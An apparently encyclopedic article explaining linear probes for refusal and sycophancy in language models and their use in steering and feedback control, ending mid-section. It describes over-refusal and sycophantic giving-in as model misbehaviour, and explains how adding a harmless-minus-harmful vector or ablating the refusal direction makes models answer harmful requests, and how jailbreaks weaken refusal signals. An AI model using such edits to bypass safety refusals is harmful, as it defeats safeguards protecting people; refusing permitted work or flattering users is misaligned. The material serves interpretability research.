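# Linear probes for refusal, sycophancy and related concepts in language models, and the limits they set on feedback control

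## Hidden states, linear probes and feedback loops

A linear probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers inside a neural network to estimate whether a concept is present. In a language model, a network that produces text one piece at a time, the concept might be refusal (the model declines a request) or sycophancy (the model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy). Researchers first built probes to study networks without changing them. Some now use a probe's output to correct a model while it runs or trains, but others think this is a mistake.

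### Hidden states and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most language models are transformers, which assign each token a vector (a list of numbers) and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as computing an update from a token's vector and adding it to that vector. After layer 20, the vector is the original plus the updates from all 20 layers.

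A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens' vectors, so the vector at the last word of a question can carry information about the whole question. The second, a small network, then processes each vector separately. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

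A hidden state, also called an activation, is the vector that a transformer holds for one token after one layer. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A model with 30 layers produces 3,000 hidden states over a 100-token answer, so anyone who builds a probe has to choose which layer and tokens to read.

There is no reason to expect a single entry of the hidden state, such as entry 512, to stand for a concept such as refusal. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of hidden states, rotate the layers' weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Individual entries therefore have no special status, so researchers look for directions that represent concepts instead. A direction is a particular mixture of entries, and the strength of a concept is how far the hidden state extends along that concept's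 direction.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts lie along directions. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) cites as evidence the success of linear probes and older work on word vectors, where the difference between the vectors for "men" and "women" roughly equals the difference between those for "king" and "queen". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts have approximate directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all do. A probe for refusal requires only that refusal has an approximate direction.

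*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why networks represent concepts as linear directions. In its simplified mathematical model of next-token prediction, the training objective and gradient descent, the standard training method, together push concepts toward linear directions. Experiments on the language model LLaMA-2 confirmed some of the theory's predictions. These results make linear representations unsurprising, but they don't establish that any given concept is represented linearly. Known exceptions include days of the week and months of the year, which models can represent as points on a circle, using two dimensions.

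Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, cite the circular case and also object that the hypothesis combines several claims. One is that a weighted sum of the entries can recover a concept. Another is that moving a hidden state by a fixed displacement changes the concept. If someone multiplies the first entry of every hidden state by ten and adjusts the later layers to compensate, the model computes exactly what it did before. But a displacement must now be ten times larger in that entry to have the same effect, while the weight on that entry must be ten times smaller to give the same sum. The displacement and the weights have the same number of entries but behave differently, so treating them as one object requires an extra assumption about how to measure lengths and angles. The common view, however, which *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis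 for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes before proposing its own, is that one direction serves for both detecting a concept and manipulating it.

### The probe and its errors

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b:

s = w·h + b

For example, if a hidden state has only three entries, h = (1, 0.5, 2), and the probe has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and constant b = −1, the sum is s = 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts this sum to a number between 0 and 1, here about 0.82. A sum of zero becomes 0.5, large positive sums approach 1 and large negative sums approach 0. Both s and σ(s) are probe readings. Training on labelled examples sets the weights and the constant.

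A reading is not yet a decision. For that one needs a threshold, above which the probe flags the example. Suppose that a refusal probe scores ten responses, five of which are refusals:

| Probe reading | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |

With a threshold of 0.5 the probe flags five responses. It catches four of the five refusals and wrongly flags one of the five responses that are not refusals. The false-positive rate is the share of examples without the concept that the probe flags, here 1/5 or 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches every refusal but doubles the false-positive rate to 40%. Raising it to 0.85 removes the false positives and misses three refusals. (The false-positive rate is not the share of alarms that are false. At a threshold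 of 0.3 that share is two in seven.)

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank examples, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The table contains 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one positive and one negative. The refusals at 0.95 and 0.90 score above all five negatives, those at 0.75 and 0.60 above four each, and the one at 0.35 above three. The positive therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

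AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every reading in the table were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.84, but a threshold of 0.5 would catch nothing, since the highest reading would be 0.475. Scores with a good AUROC can therefore be useless at a chosen threshold. AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, which concerns how often examples with a score of, say, 0.8 are actually positive.

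A concept can also be present in the hidden states, and produce a high probe reading, without appearing in the text. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained probes of this form on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, for 17 categories of concept. The probes reached an average AUROC of 0.86. They then instructed the model to avoid a concept and kept only the runs in which it did so. In those runs, readings at the last token were still higher on average than when the concept played no part in the prompt, by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1 at the layer with the largest difference. The readings also rose when the instruction described the concept without naming it, so the increase was not due only to the concept's name appearing in the prompt.

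### Steering

A probe leaves the hidden state as it found it. Steering changes a model's behaviour by editing its hidden states while it runs, and the simplest edit is to add a vector:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α sets its strength; a negative α reverses its direction. The most common choice of v is a mean-difference direction, the average hidden state on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. For example, to make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) adds the average hidden state on harmless prompts minus the average on harmful ones. Directional ablation instead removes the part of the hidden state that lies along a direction.

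Steering is appealing largely because it requires no retraining, but each edit moves hidden states away from the values they took during training. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) note in *Right Token, Right Time* that most methods push every token equally, including those that already agree with the target, and that fluency declines as the push gets stronger. A natural response is to steer only when a measurement shows that it is needed.

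### Feedback loops

A household thermostat uses feedback control. The owner sets it to 20 °C (the setpoint), and its thermometer (the sensor) measures the room at 18 °C. The thermostat switches on the heater (the actuator) because of the 2 °C difference (the error). The heater warms the room, the thermometer measures again, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop because each correction depends on a measurement of what earlier corrections did. A boiler on a timer is an open loop because it burns for an hour every morning regardless of the room's temperature.

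The parts carry over to a language model as follows.

| Part | Thermostat | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | thermometer | linear probe |
| Setpoint | chosen temperature | chosen probe reading |
| Error | setpoint minus temperature | setpoint minus probe reading |
| Actuator | heater | edit to the hidden state |

Eshraghi and colleagues built such a loop. At each token, their controller measures how far the hidden state extends along a chosen direction, in standard deviations above or below a typical value. If the setpoint is 0.5 and the reading is −0.7, the error is 1.2. A larger error makes the controller more likely to add the steering vector at that token, but the vector's strength stays the same. Their sensor is a fixed direction rather than a trained classifier, but it has the same role in the loop. They also warn that such loops can oscillate or drift, because each edit changes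 the measurement that the next edit depends on.

*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) compares open-loop and closed-loop steering in an art installation, where a small language model writes an endless sea story in the manner of Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*. An artist rated each of the novella's 529 paragraphs from 0 (calm) to 12 (hurricane), and the sequence of ratings served as a moving setpoint. The open-loop version used the steering setting that had come closest to the target in earlier tests. The closed-loop version generated several continuations under different settings, scored each with a probe, and kept the one nearest the target. The rank correlation between probe reading and target (1 means identical ordering) was 0.80 for the open loop and 0.96 for the closed loop.

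Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the second figure is circular, because the same probe chose the passages and then graded them. The artist therefore rated a shuffled sample of passages in isolation. His ratings of the closed-loop passages had a correlation of 0.88 with the target, compared with 0.29 for passages from a model that received its targets as written instructions. The loop evidently did control how stormy the prose was. Its advantage over fixed steering is less certain, because that comparison relies on the probe's own scores.

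The method of Nguyen and colleagues is open loop in the sense used here, although they describe it as closed loop. Their error is the difference between the average hidden states of two datasets, followed from layer to layer, and they compute the corrections from those datasets beforehand. When the model later answers a user, the method does not measure that answer and adjust the corrections.

The thermostat comparison is imperfect, because a heater changes the thermometer's reading by warming the room, while an edit to a language model can directly change the vector that the probe reads. If the probe reads the hidden state after the edit, adding αv immediately changes the raw reading by α(w·v), whatever the model goes on to write. This part of the change is called the direct effect on the reading, and it is separate from any change in behaviour.

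### From diagnosis to control

Probes originally had a different purpose. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced them in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as diagnostic tools for networks that classify images. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer, using the many-category version of the formula above, and measured how well it predicted the image's category. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the error fell from 99% at the raw input to 31% at the deepest layer they probed, with almost no increases along the way. In another test, they added a shortcut around the first half of a network far too deep to train normally. The network then trained, but the probes showed that the bypassed half contributed nothing.

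Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers and insisted that measuring must never influence the model. Later in the paper, they considered training a network so that certain layers became less useful to linear classifiers. They observed that the probes would then be invasive and would feed "a strange kind of signal back to the model".

According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a team at Google has since added probes to deployed versions of Gemini, the company's language model. The feedback loops of Wei and Eshraghi and their colleagues use readings of hidden states to decide what a model writes next. The present dispute is over whether probe readings should be allowed to drive corrections of this kind, during use or training, or should only raise alarms, with a separate check deciding what happens next.

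## How a probe for refusal or sycophancy is trained

A linear probe's weights and constant are fitted to labelled examples, so the choice of examples determines what the probe measures. Training a refusal probe involves defining refusal, collecting examples with and without it, labelling them, choosing which hidden states to read, fitting the weights, and testing the result on text from other sources. No fitting method can correct mistakes made in the earlier steps.

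### Examples and labels

Refusal is hard to define because models decline requests for several reasons. A request may be dangerous, too vague to answer, or beyond what the model can do. Models also refuse harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room. Researchers call this over-refusal. A probe trained only on dangerous requests may not detect the other kinds of refusal.

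The easiest way to label examples is by prompt condition, counting every harmful request as a positive and every harmless one as a negative, whatever the model answered. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) computed its refusal direction this way. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) did the equivalent for sycophancy by running the same question twice, once with an instruction to be sycophantic and once with an instruction not to be. A harmful request counts as a positive even if the model complies, so strictly speaking the label is for harmfulness, not refusal.

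Labelling by the model's output avoids this problem. To measure behaviour, Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Matching phrases is quick, but it counts an apology for a typing error as a refusal and misses refusals that are worded unusually. A judge model, a second language model that grades the text, recognises paraphrased refusals more reliably. It can also compare an answer with a reference answer, which a sycophancy label usually requires. But the judge's mistakes enter the training labels, and a probe that reproduces them will look accurate if the same judge grades the test set.

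### Layer, token and pooling

Researchers usually choose a layer by fitting a separate probe at each one and keeping the probe that does best on validation data, a set of examples reserved for such choices and kept out of the final test.

Which token the probe reads depends on its purpose. A chat model receives each request inside a template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's text ends and the answer begins. At the last template token, the model has processed the whole request but has not started its answer, so a probe there can predict a refusal in advance. To detect flattery in an answer, a probe has to read the answer's tokens and needs a rule for combining their hidden states into one score, a step called pooling.

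Mean pooling averages over the tokens. For a linear probe, scoring the average hidden state gives the same number as averaging the raw token scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses mean pooling for its linear baseline. Max pooling takes the highest token score instead. If a 100-token answer contains 10 flattering tokens that score 1 and the rest score 0, mean pooling gives 0.1. It gives only 0.05 if the answer is twice as long with the same 10 flattering tokens. Max pooling gives 1 in both cases, but it also picks up spurious high scores. If each token in an answer with no flattery has an independent 1% chance of a spurious high score, a 100-token answer has a 63% chance of at least one.

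The simplest option is to read only the last token. Its hidden state compresses the earlier text, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that pooling across tokens recovers signal that no single position keeps. But a direction fitted at one position may not work at others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token, applied them to every token and kept the highest score, which lowered the AUROC. The paper attributes the drop to the mismatch between positions rather than to max pooling itself, since it did not test directions fitted on all tokens.

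An attention-pooled probe learns which tokens matter. It has a second trained vector q, which sets each token's share a_t of a weighted average:

a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_u exp(q·h_u)

s = w·(Σ_t a_t h_t) + b

If q is zero, every token has the same weight and the result is mean pooling. In the example above, suppose q·h is 3 for the flattering tokens and 0 for the rest. The ten flattering tokens then receive 69% of the weight, and the reading rises from 0.1 to 0.69. Training can be sensitive to the random starting point, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the scores of three attention probes trained from different seeds.

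Attention pooling should help most when the evidence is in a few tokens and there are enough positive examples for the probe to learn which ones. When positives are rare, the training signal for finding those tokens is weak. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) recoded hidden states by their angles to 600 reference points so that a probe trained on one model could work on another. On these recoded states, attention pooling was consistently worse than mean pooling, and the paper suggests this weak signal as a possible reason. With class-balanced training, attention pooling nearly matched mean pooling on short responses but remained much worse on long ones, where it might have been expected to help. On ordinary hidden states from a single model, the two methods performed about equally well.

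### Fitting the weights

The standard method is regularised logistic regression. Let y_i be +1 for an example with the concept and −1 for one without it, and let x_i be its hidden state after standardisation, which subtracts each entry's average and divides by its standard deviation. Training finds the w and b that minimise

L(w, b) = (1/n) Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i(w·x_i + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term penalises wrong scores. A positive example has a loss of 0.20 if its raw reading is 1.5, and 1.70 if its raw reading is −1.5. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Hidden states have thousands of entries and datasets often have only hundreds of examples, so some direction will usually separate the training data perfectly. In that case, without the penalty, doubling all the weights would always reduce the loss, so they would grow without limit. *RAPTOR*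 (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries several values of λ, keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy, and refits the probe on the training and validation data together.

The mean-difference direction is v = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the positive and negative examples, so computing it doesn't require searching for weights. To use it as a probe, one takes v as the weights and sets the threshold halfway between the two averages. The method treats each entry separately, so it works less well when entries are correlated.

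Take a hidden state with two entries. Negatives average (0, 0) and positives average (2, 0). Within each class both entries have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because formal language raises both of them. The mean-difference direction is proportional to (1, 0), so it ignores the second entry, which has the same average in both classes. But that entry shows how much of the first is due to formality. The covariance correction makes use of this. If Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances within the classes, the corrected direction is

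w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

which here is proportional to (1, −0.8). A formal negative at (1.5, 1.5) shows the difference. Both directions put the threshold at 1. The mean-difference probe scores this example 1.5 and wrongly flags it, while the corrected probe scores it 1.5 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.3.

| | Mean difference | Covariance-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (1, −0.8) |
| Distance between class averages | 2 | 2 |
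| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.6 |
| Share misclassified | 16% | 5% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The last two rows assume bell-shaped distributions. Under the same assumption, logistic regression with plenty of data and a small penalty λ finds the corrected direction. As λ grows very large, its direction approaches the mean difference of the standardised entries.

The correction requires estimating Σ, which contains about 8 million distinct numbers for a hidden state with 4,000 entries, far more than a few hundred examples can determine. Gao and colleagues compared the methods on six language models and six datasets, which covered concepts such as sentiment, sarcasm and hate speech but not refusal or sycophancy. At the best layer, logistic probes averaged 86.6% accuracy and mean-difference probes 82.7%. When the researchers repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the training data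 and recomputed the directions, the mean-difference directions changed less, averaged over layers. Logistic regression is therefore the better choice for classification alone, but a developer who wants to reuse the direction has some reason to accept the lower accuracy of a mean-difference probe.

A small nonlinear probe passes the hidden state through an intermediate layer before the final sum, so it can detect patterns that no weighted sum can, such as a concept that is present when exactly one of two features is. Gao and colleagues tested a nonlinear method, though not a small network of this kind, and its best-layer accuracy was 86.4%, almost the same as the logistic probe's. On a dataset about cities, its accuracy averaged over all layers was 1 to 4 points higher than the logistic probe's in every model. At the best layer, both scored about 99%, so the nonlinear method helped there mainly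 in layers where a linear probe did poorly. A nonlinear probe also has no single direction to reuse for steering.

### Testing on other sources

Testing a probe on a random split of one dataset tends to overstate how well it generalizes, because both parts share a writing style. The problem is worse when the positive and negative examples come from different sources. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful requests from four collections and their harmless ones from a fifth, so a probe could separate the classes using any consistent difference in style between the collections, without detecting harm. Research on shortcuts and control tasks addresses this problem.

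The basic precaution is to hold out whole sources. A probe trained on two collections of harmful requests should be tested on a third, along with harmless requests from a new source that resemble the harmful ones in topic and wording. All versions of a question must also stay on the same side of the split. For each concept, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu divided their 748 questions into separate groups for computing directions, choosing layers and running the final tests. They made this division by question, before running any circuit experiment.

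### Refusal: one direction or several

The idea that one direction governs refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and computed a mean-difference vector at every layer and every template token after the request. They then tested these vectors on 32 further requests of each kind and kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal and little effect on other behaviour. They therefore chose the layer by the vector's effect on behaviour, rather than by probe accuracy as is usual.

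In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction from the hidden states reduced refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals made for other reasons share this direction. They built 11 sets of prompts, covering dangerous requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, incomplete questions and over-refusal, and computed a mean-difference direction for each set. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity in Gemma-2-9B was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

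Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and benign requests together. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) also found groups of effective refusal directions, spanning up to five dimensions, in every model it tested.

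These findings are compatible with the original experiments, which showed that one direction is enough to change refusal but did not show that it captures every refusal. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, a shift of one unit along one raises the reading along the other by only half a unit. A probe trained on dangerous requests could therefore give low readings when the model declines because a question is incomplete, even though shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction produces refusals of every kind.

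The requests a model refuses are mostly harmful, so a probe trained on harmful and harmless requests might detect either harmfulness or refusal. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined harmful requests the model wrongly accepted and harmless requests it wrongly refused. They averaged the hidden states of correctly refused harmful requests and, separately, of correctly accepted harmless ones, then checked which average the hidden states of the wrongly handled requests resembled more. They did this at the last token of the user's request and at the last template token, in two Llama models and one Qwen model.

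| | Last token of the request | Last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | resembles refused harmful requests | resembles accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | resembles accepted harmless requests | resembles refused harmful requests |

At the end of the request, the hidden states group mainly by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, they group by whether the model is about to refuse, though in Llama 2 this happens only in the later layers. These patterns are averages, so individual requests can deviate from them.

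Zhao and colleagues also tested the distinction by steering. They followed harmless requests with a question, such as whether the request could cause harm, that the model normally answers "No". Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction shifted the answer towards "Yes", but pushing along the refusal direction left it at "No". They also found that certain jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. A harmfulness probe would therefore give a high reading on such a prompt even though a refusal probe would give a low one. To train a probe for refusal itself, a developer should include refused harmless requests among the positives and accepted harmful ones among the negatives.

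### Sycophancy, justified agreement and agreeableness

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, defined sycophancy narrowly, as switching from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user objects. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. After each answer, the user expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure. GPT-4o graded the answers before and after the objection. Gemma switched from right to wrong on 21% of the questions, stayed right on 31%, stayed wrong on 36% and switched from wrong to right on 11%.

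They then trained logistic probes on the hidden state after each layer, the output of each layer's feed-forward network, and the output of each attention head. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and move different information between tokens. In Gemma, the hidden-state probe reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and the feed-forward probe reached 97.3% around layer 10. For comparison, always guessing "not sycophantic" would score about 60% on a set that had right-to-wrong switches and retained correct answers in Gemma's proportions. Only a small group of heads in the middle layers gave high accuracy, and their attention was concentrated on the user's objection and the model's own apology.

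So the signal is not confined to the heads, despite the paper's title. The argument for focusing on them is that steering reduced sycophancy more when applied there. The 99.6% accuracy may partly reflect the probe recognising apologetic wording, which would explain why accuracy was already high in early layers. A model can apologise without being sycophantic, as in one answer printed by Genadi and colleagues, where it apologises and then repeats the correct answer.

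What such a probe learns depends heavily on its negative examples. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 1 when the model agrees with the user, and another is 1 when the user's claim is false. Giving in to a false claim is then (1, 1), agreeing with a true claim is (1, 0) and correcting a false claim is (0, 1). The last three columns show the readings of mean-difference probes that all use giving in as the positive case but are trained against different negatives.

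| Response | Entries | Negatives: justified agreement | Negatives: corrections | Negatives: both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a false claim | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agrees with a true claim | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Corrects a false claim | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A probe trained with only justified agreement as negative examples detects false claims, so it also flags a model that corrects its user. If the negatives are only corrections, the probe detects agreement instead. A threshold of 0.75 isolates sycophancy only when the negatives include both. Genadi and colleagues illustrate their labels with a negative example in which the model kept a correct answer under pressure. If all their negatives are like this, the training data contain no justified concessions, and readers can't tell from the probe's accuracy whether it would also flag the 11% of cases in which the user's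 doubt led the model to the right answer.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, built a dataset that separates sycophantic agreement, justified agreement and exaggerated praise. In one example, a user states that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks the model for its view. The researchers kept only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, since agreement with a false claim might otherwise reflect ignorance. They then computed a mean-difference direction for each of the three behaviors, using all other examples as negatives.

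In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and justified agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. A probe on these layers would therefore mostly detect agreement of either kind, even with well-chosen negative examples. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. In the middle layers, the directions separated the two behaviours with an AUROC above 0.97. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both throughout, so a probe for false agreement may miss flattery. That would be a serious gap, because according to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), unwarranted praise is among the behaviours that experts most consistently recognise as sycophantic, while they disagree about many others.

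Agreeableness, one of the Big Five personality traits, is a general disposition to be warm and cooperative. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak et al., 2025) treats it this way, using statements that express the presence or absence of a trait. Agreeableness differs from sycophancy, because an agreeable reply can gently correct a false claim and a sycophantic one can be a curt "yes." If the positives for a sycophancy probe are warm replies and the negatives are cold ones, the probe will learn to detect warmth, so the negatives should include friendly replies that disagree.

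*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) also points out that two models can have the same score on a measure that combines several forms of sycophancy, although one seeks approval and the other avoids conflict, and that they may need different remedies. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) proposes to build sycophancy out of directions for personality traits. It predicts, for example, that one mixture of traits would make a model agree more often, especially with emotional statements. Vennemeyer and colleagues' results show that such a mixture would model sycophancy only if it distinguished false agreement from justified agreement.

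Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured how much of each behaviour a single direction accounts for in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For refusal, they switched off 3,000 connections that feed the refusal direction at layer 15. The model's refusal score at the end of the prompt, measured in log-odds, fell from 4.9 to −9.7. They then restored only the hidden state's position along that direction, which is one number at each prompt token. The score rose to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss.

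The sycophancy test compared runs with sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions. It took a direction from hidden states averaged over the response, and replaced the sycophantic run's position along it with the other run's. This removed 30% of the difference in the model's preference between sycophantic and normal answers. Replacing everything in the hidden state except that position removed 49%, and replacing the whole hidden state removed 81%. The 94% for refusal and the 30% for sycophancy come from different tests on one model, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, a sycophancy probe that uses only this direction would miss much of what the instruction changed.

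## The case for letting a probe drive the correction

A fixed edit pushes every answer by the same amount, although answers differ in how much correction they need. Suppose a developer wants the raw reading of a sycophancy probe to be −1 or lower, and three answers have readings of 4, 0 and −3. An edit that lowers every reading by 3 takes them to 1, −3 and −6. The first answer is still above the limit, and the last has moved as far as the others although it needed no correction. A controller that uses the readings can lower them by 5, 1 and 0, which brings all three answers within the limit and moves the hidden states less in total.

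Moving activations needlessly can damage a model's other abilities. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) tested Activation Addition, which adds the same vector to every input, on Llama-3-8B. The share of toxic continuations fell from 5.1% to 0.6%, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, fell from 66% to 48%. Mean-AcT also adds fixed vectors, but it computes each layer's vector after applying the edits to earlier layers. It reduced toxicity to 0.7% and left the MMLU score at 66%.

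Measurement is therefore worthwhile mainly if the need for correction varies widely, which it seems to. For each prompt and layer, Gao and colleagues calculated the smallest edit that would bring a probe's reading to a chosen target. Between 17% and 46% of the prompt–layer pairs needed no edit, depending on the dataset and the direction of steering. On CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, the median edit for steering away from the concept was 10.5, but one edit in ten was larger than 66. A fixed strength suited to the median would be far too weak for those. These figures overstate how much the prompts themselves differ, because some of the spread comes from differences between layers. A fixed edit could allow for those differences by using a different strength at each layer.

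Control engineers also prefer measurement because it works without an exact prediction of how a system will respond. A thermostat doesn't need to predict how fast a room will lose heat, because it keeps measuring the temperature. Similarly, no one can predict exactly how a change at layer 10 of a language model will spread through the next 20 layers, but a controller could keep measuring the hidden states. This would add little computation, since the model computes those states anyway and a linear reading takes one multiplication per entry.

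There is also the question of what to do after an alarm. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, point out that detecting an unsafe hidden state does not show how to steer the model towards a safer continuation. A developer can cut off the reply or replace it with a refusal, but neither is a good way to treat a distressed user whose conversation is slowly going wrong. A small correction lets the conversation continue. (Some researchers extend this reasoning to training and use probe readings as rewards, which raises problems of its own.)

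These arguments support only methods that measure something relevant. An edit must depend on the current conversation to suit it, and the edits must also form a closed loop to compensate for unpredictable effects. Several methods described in the language of control lack one or both of these properties.

### Switching steering on and scaling it

The simplest use of a measurement is as a switch. Lee and colleagues' conditional activation steering compares the hidden state of the prompt with a condition vector c, which might represent requests for a certain kind of content:

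h′ = h + αv if sim(h, c) > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

Here sim measures how closely the hidden state aligns with c, and θ is a threshold. If v is a refusal vector, the model can refuse one category of request and answer the rest normally, whereas unconditional steering would increase refusals of all requests. The error signal is binary. The method measures the current prompt, but once steering is triggered, its strength stays the same regardless of its effect.

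A graded rule uses more of the information in the reading. Adaptive Activation Steering, a method for making answers more truthful, pushes harder as the probe's truthfulness score p falls. The basic form of such a rule is

h′ = h + α(1 − p)v

The error signal is the gap between the probe's score and 1, and the controller multiplies it by α to set the size of the push. With α = 10, a hidden state that scores 0.9 receives a push of 1 and one that scores 0.2 receives a push of 8, so the push depends on the current conversation. If the controller repeats the measurement at later tokens, it also measures some of the effect of its earlier pushes. But α is still a guess, because a push of 8 might leave the second hidden state well short of a score of 0.9 or carry it far beyond, depending on the probe's weights.

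### Steering to a target

The guesswork disappears if the developer chooses where the reading should end up and solves for the edit. Let v be a direction of length 1, so that v·h, called the projection, is how far the hidden state extends along it. To bring the projection to a target β*, the edit is

h′ = h + (β* − v·h)v

The edit adds (β* − v·h)v to the hidden state h, where v is the probe's unit direction and β* is the target projection. If the current projection v·h is 1.2 and the target is 3, the edit adds 1.8v. Skifstad and colleagues prove that no smaller edit reaches the target, because movement perpendicular to v adds length without changing the projection. Directional ablation, which Arditi and colleagues used to reduce refusal, is the special case β* = 0. It removes the hidden state's entire component along the refusal direction, so the size of the edit already depends on the current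 conversation.

Gao and colleagues' RAPTOR applies the same idea to a trained probe. Let g = ω·h + b be the probe's raw reading and ‖ω‖ the length of its weight vector. Moving the hidden state by α along the probe's direction changes g by α‖ω‖. To bring the probability up to a target p₀, the required strength is therefore

α = max(0, (g₀ − g)/‖ω‖), where g₀ = log(p₀/(1 − p₀))

Because of the max, the rule does not edit a hidden state that is already past the target. Gao and colleagues took this rule from an earlier method, GCAV, and set p₀ to 0.9999, which makes g₀ about 9.2. If the probe outputs 0.2, then g is −1.4, and with a weight vector of length 2 the strength is (9.2 + 1.4)/2 = 5.3. To remove a concept, they reversed the rule and set the target to 0.0001. They could also skip layers where the probe was inaccurate on validation data, since an inaccurate probe gives a poor direction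 for the edit.

An extreme target requires large edits. Raising a reading from 0.5 to 0.9 requires changing g by 2.2, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9999 requires changing g by 9.2. In the reported tests, the median edit strength ranged from 3.6 to 12.4 across datasets, and the largest edit had a strength of 249.

Their main measure of control was the share of prompt–layer pairs whose final probe reading reached the target region. It was 100% for all four datasets, in both directions. This was guaranteed, because the formula solves for the edit that puts the reading there. The result shows that the arithmetic is right, but it does not measure what the model then wrote.

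Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and they had a judge model rate the text generated from 100 neutral prompts about films, each run with three random seeds. Where all outputs were valid, the directions from their probe changed sentiment more than those from a rival probe-training method, with comparable quality and naturalness. However, both methods set their strength by the same rule, so the test compares two ways of finding a direction and doesn't show that a measured edit works better than a fixed one.

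### A floor for the Assistant persona

A target pulls low and high readings to the same value. Often a developer only wants to keep the reading out of a bad range, and a floor is enough. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a floor in *The Assistant Axis* to stabilise a model's persona, the character it adopts in conversation.

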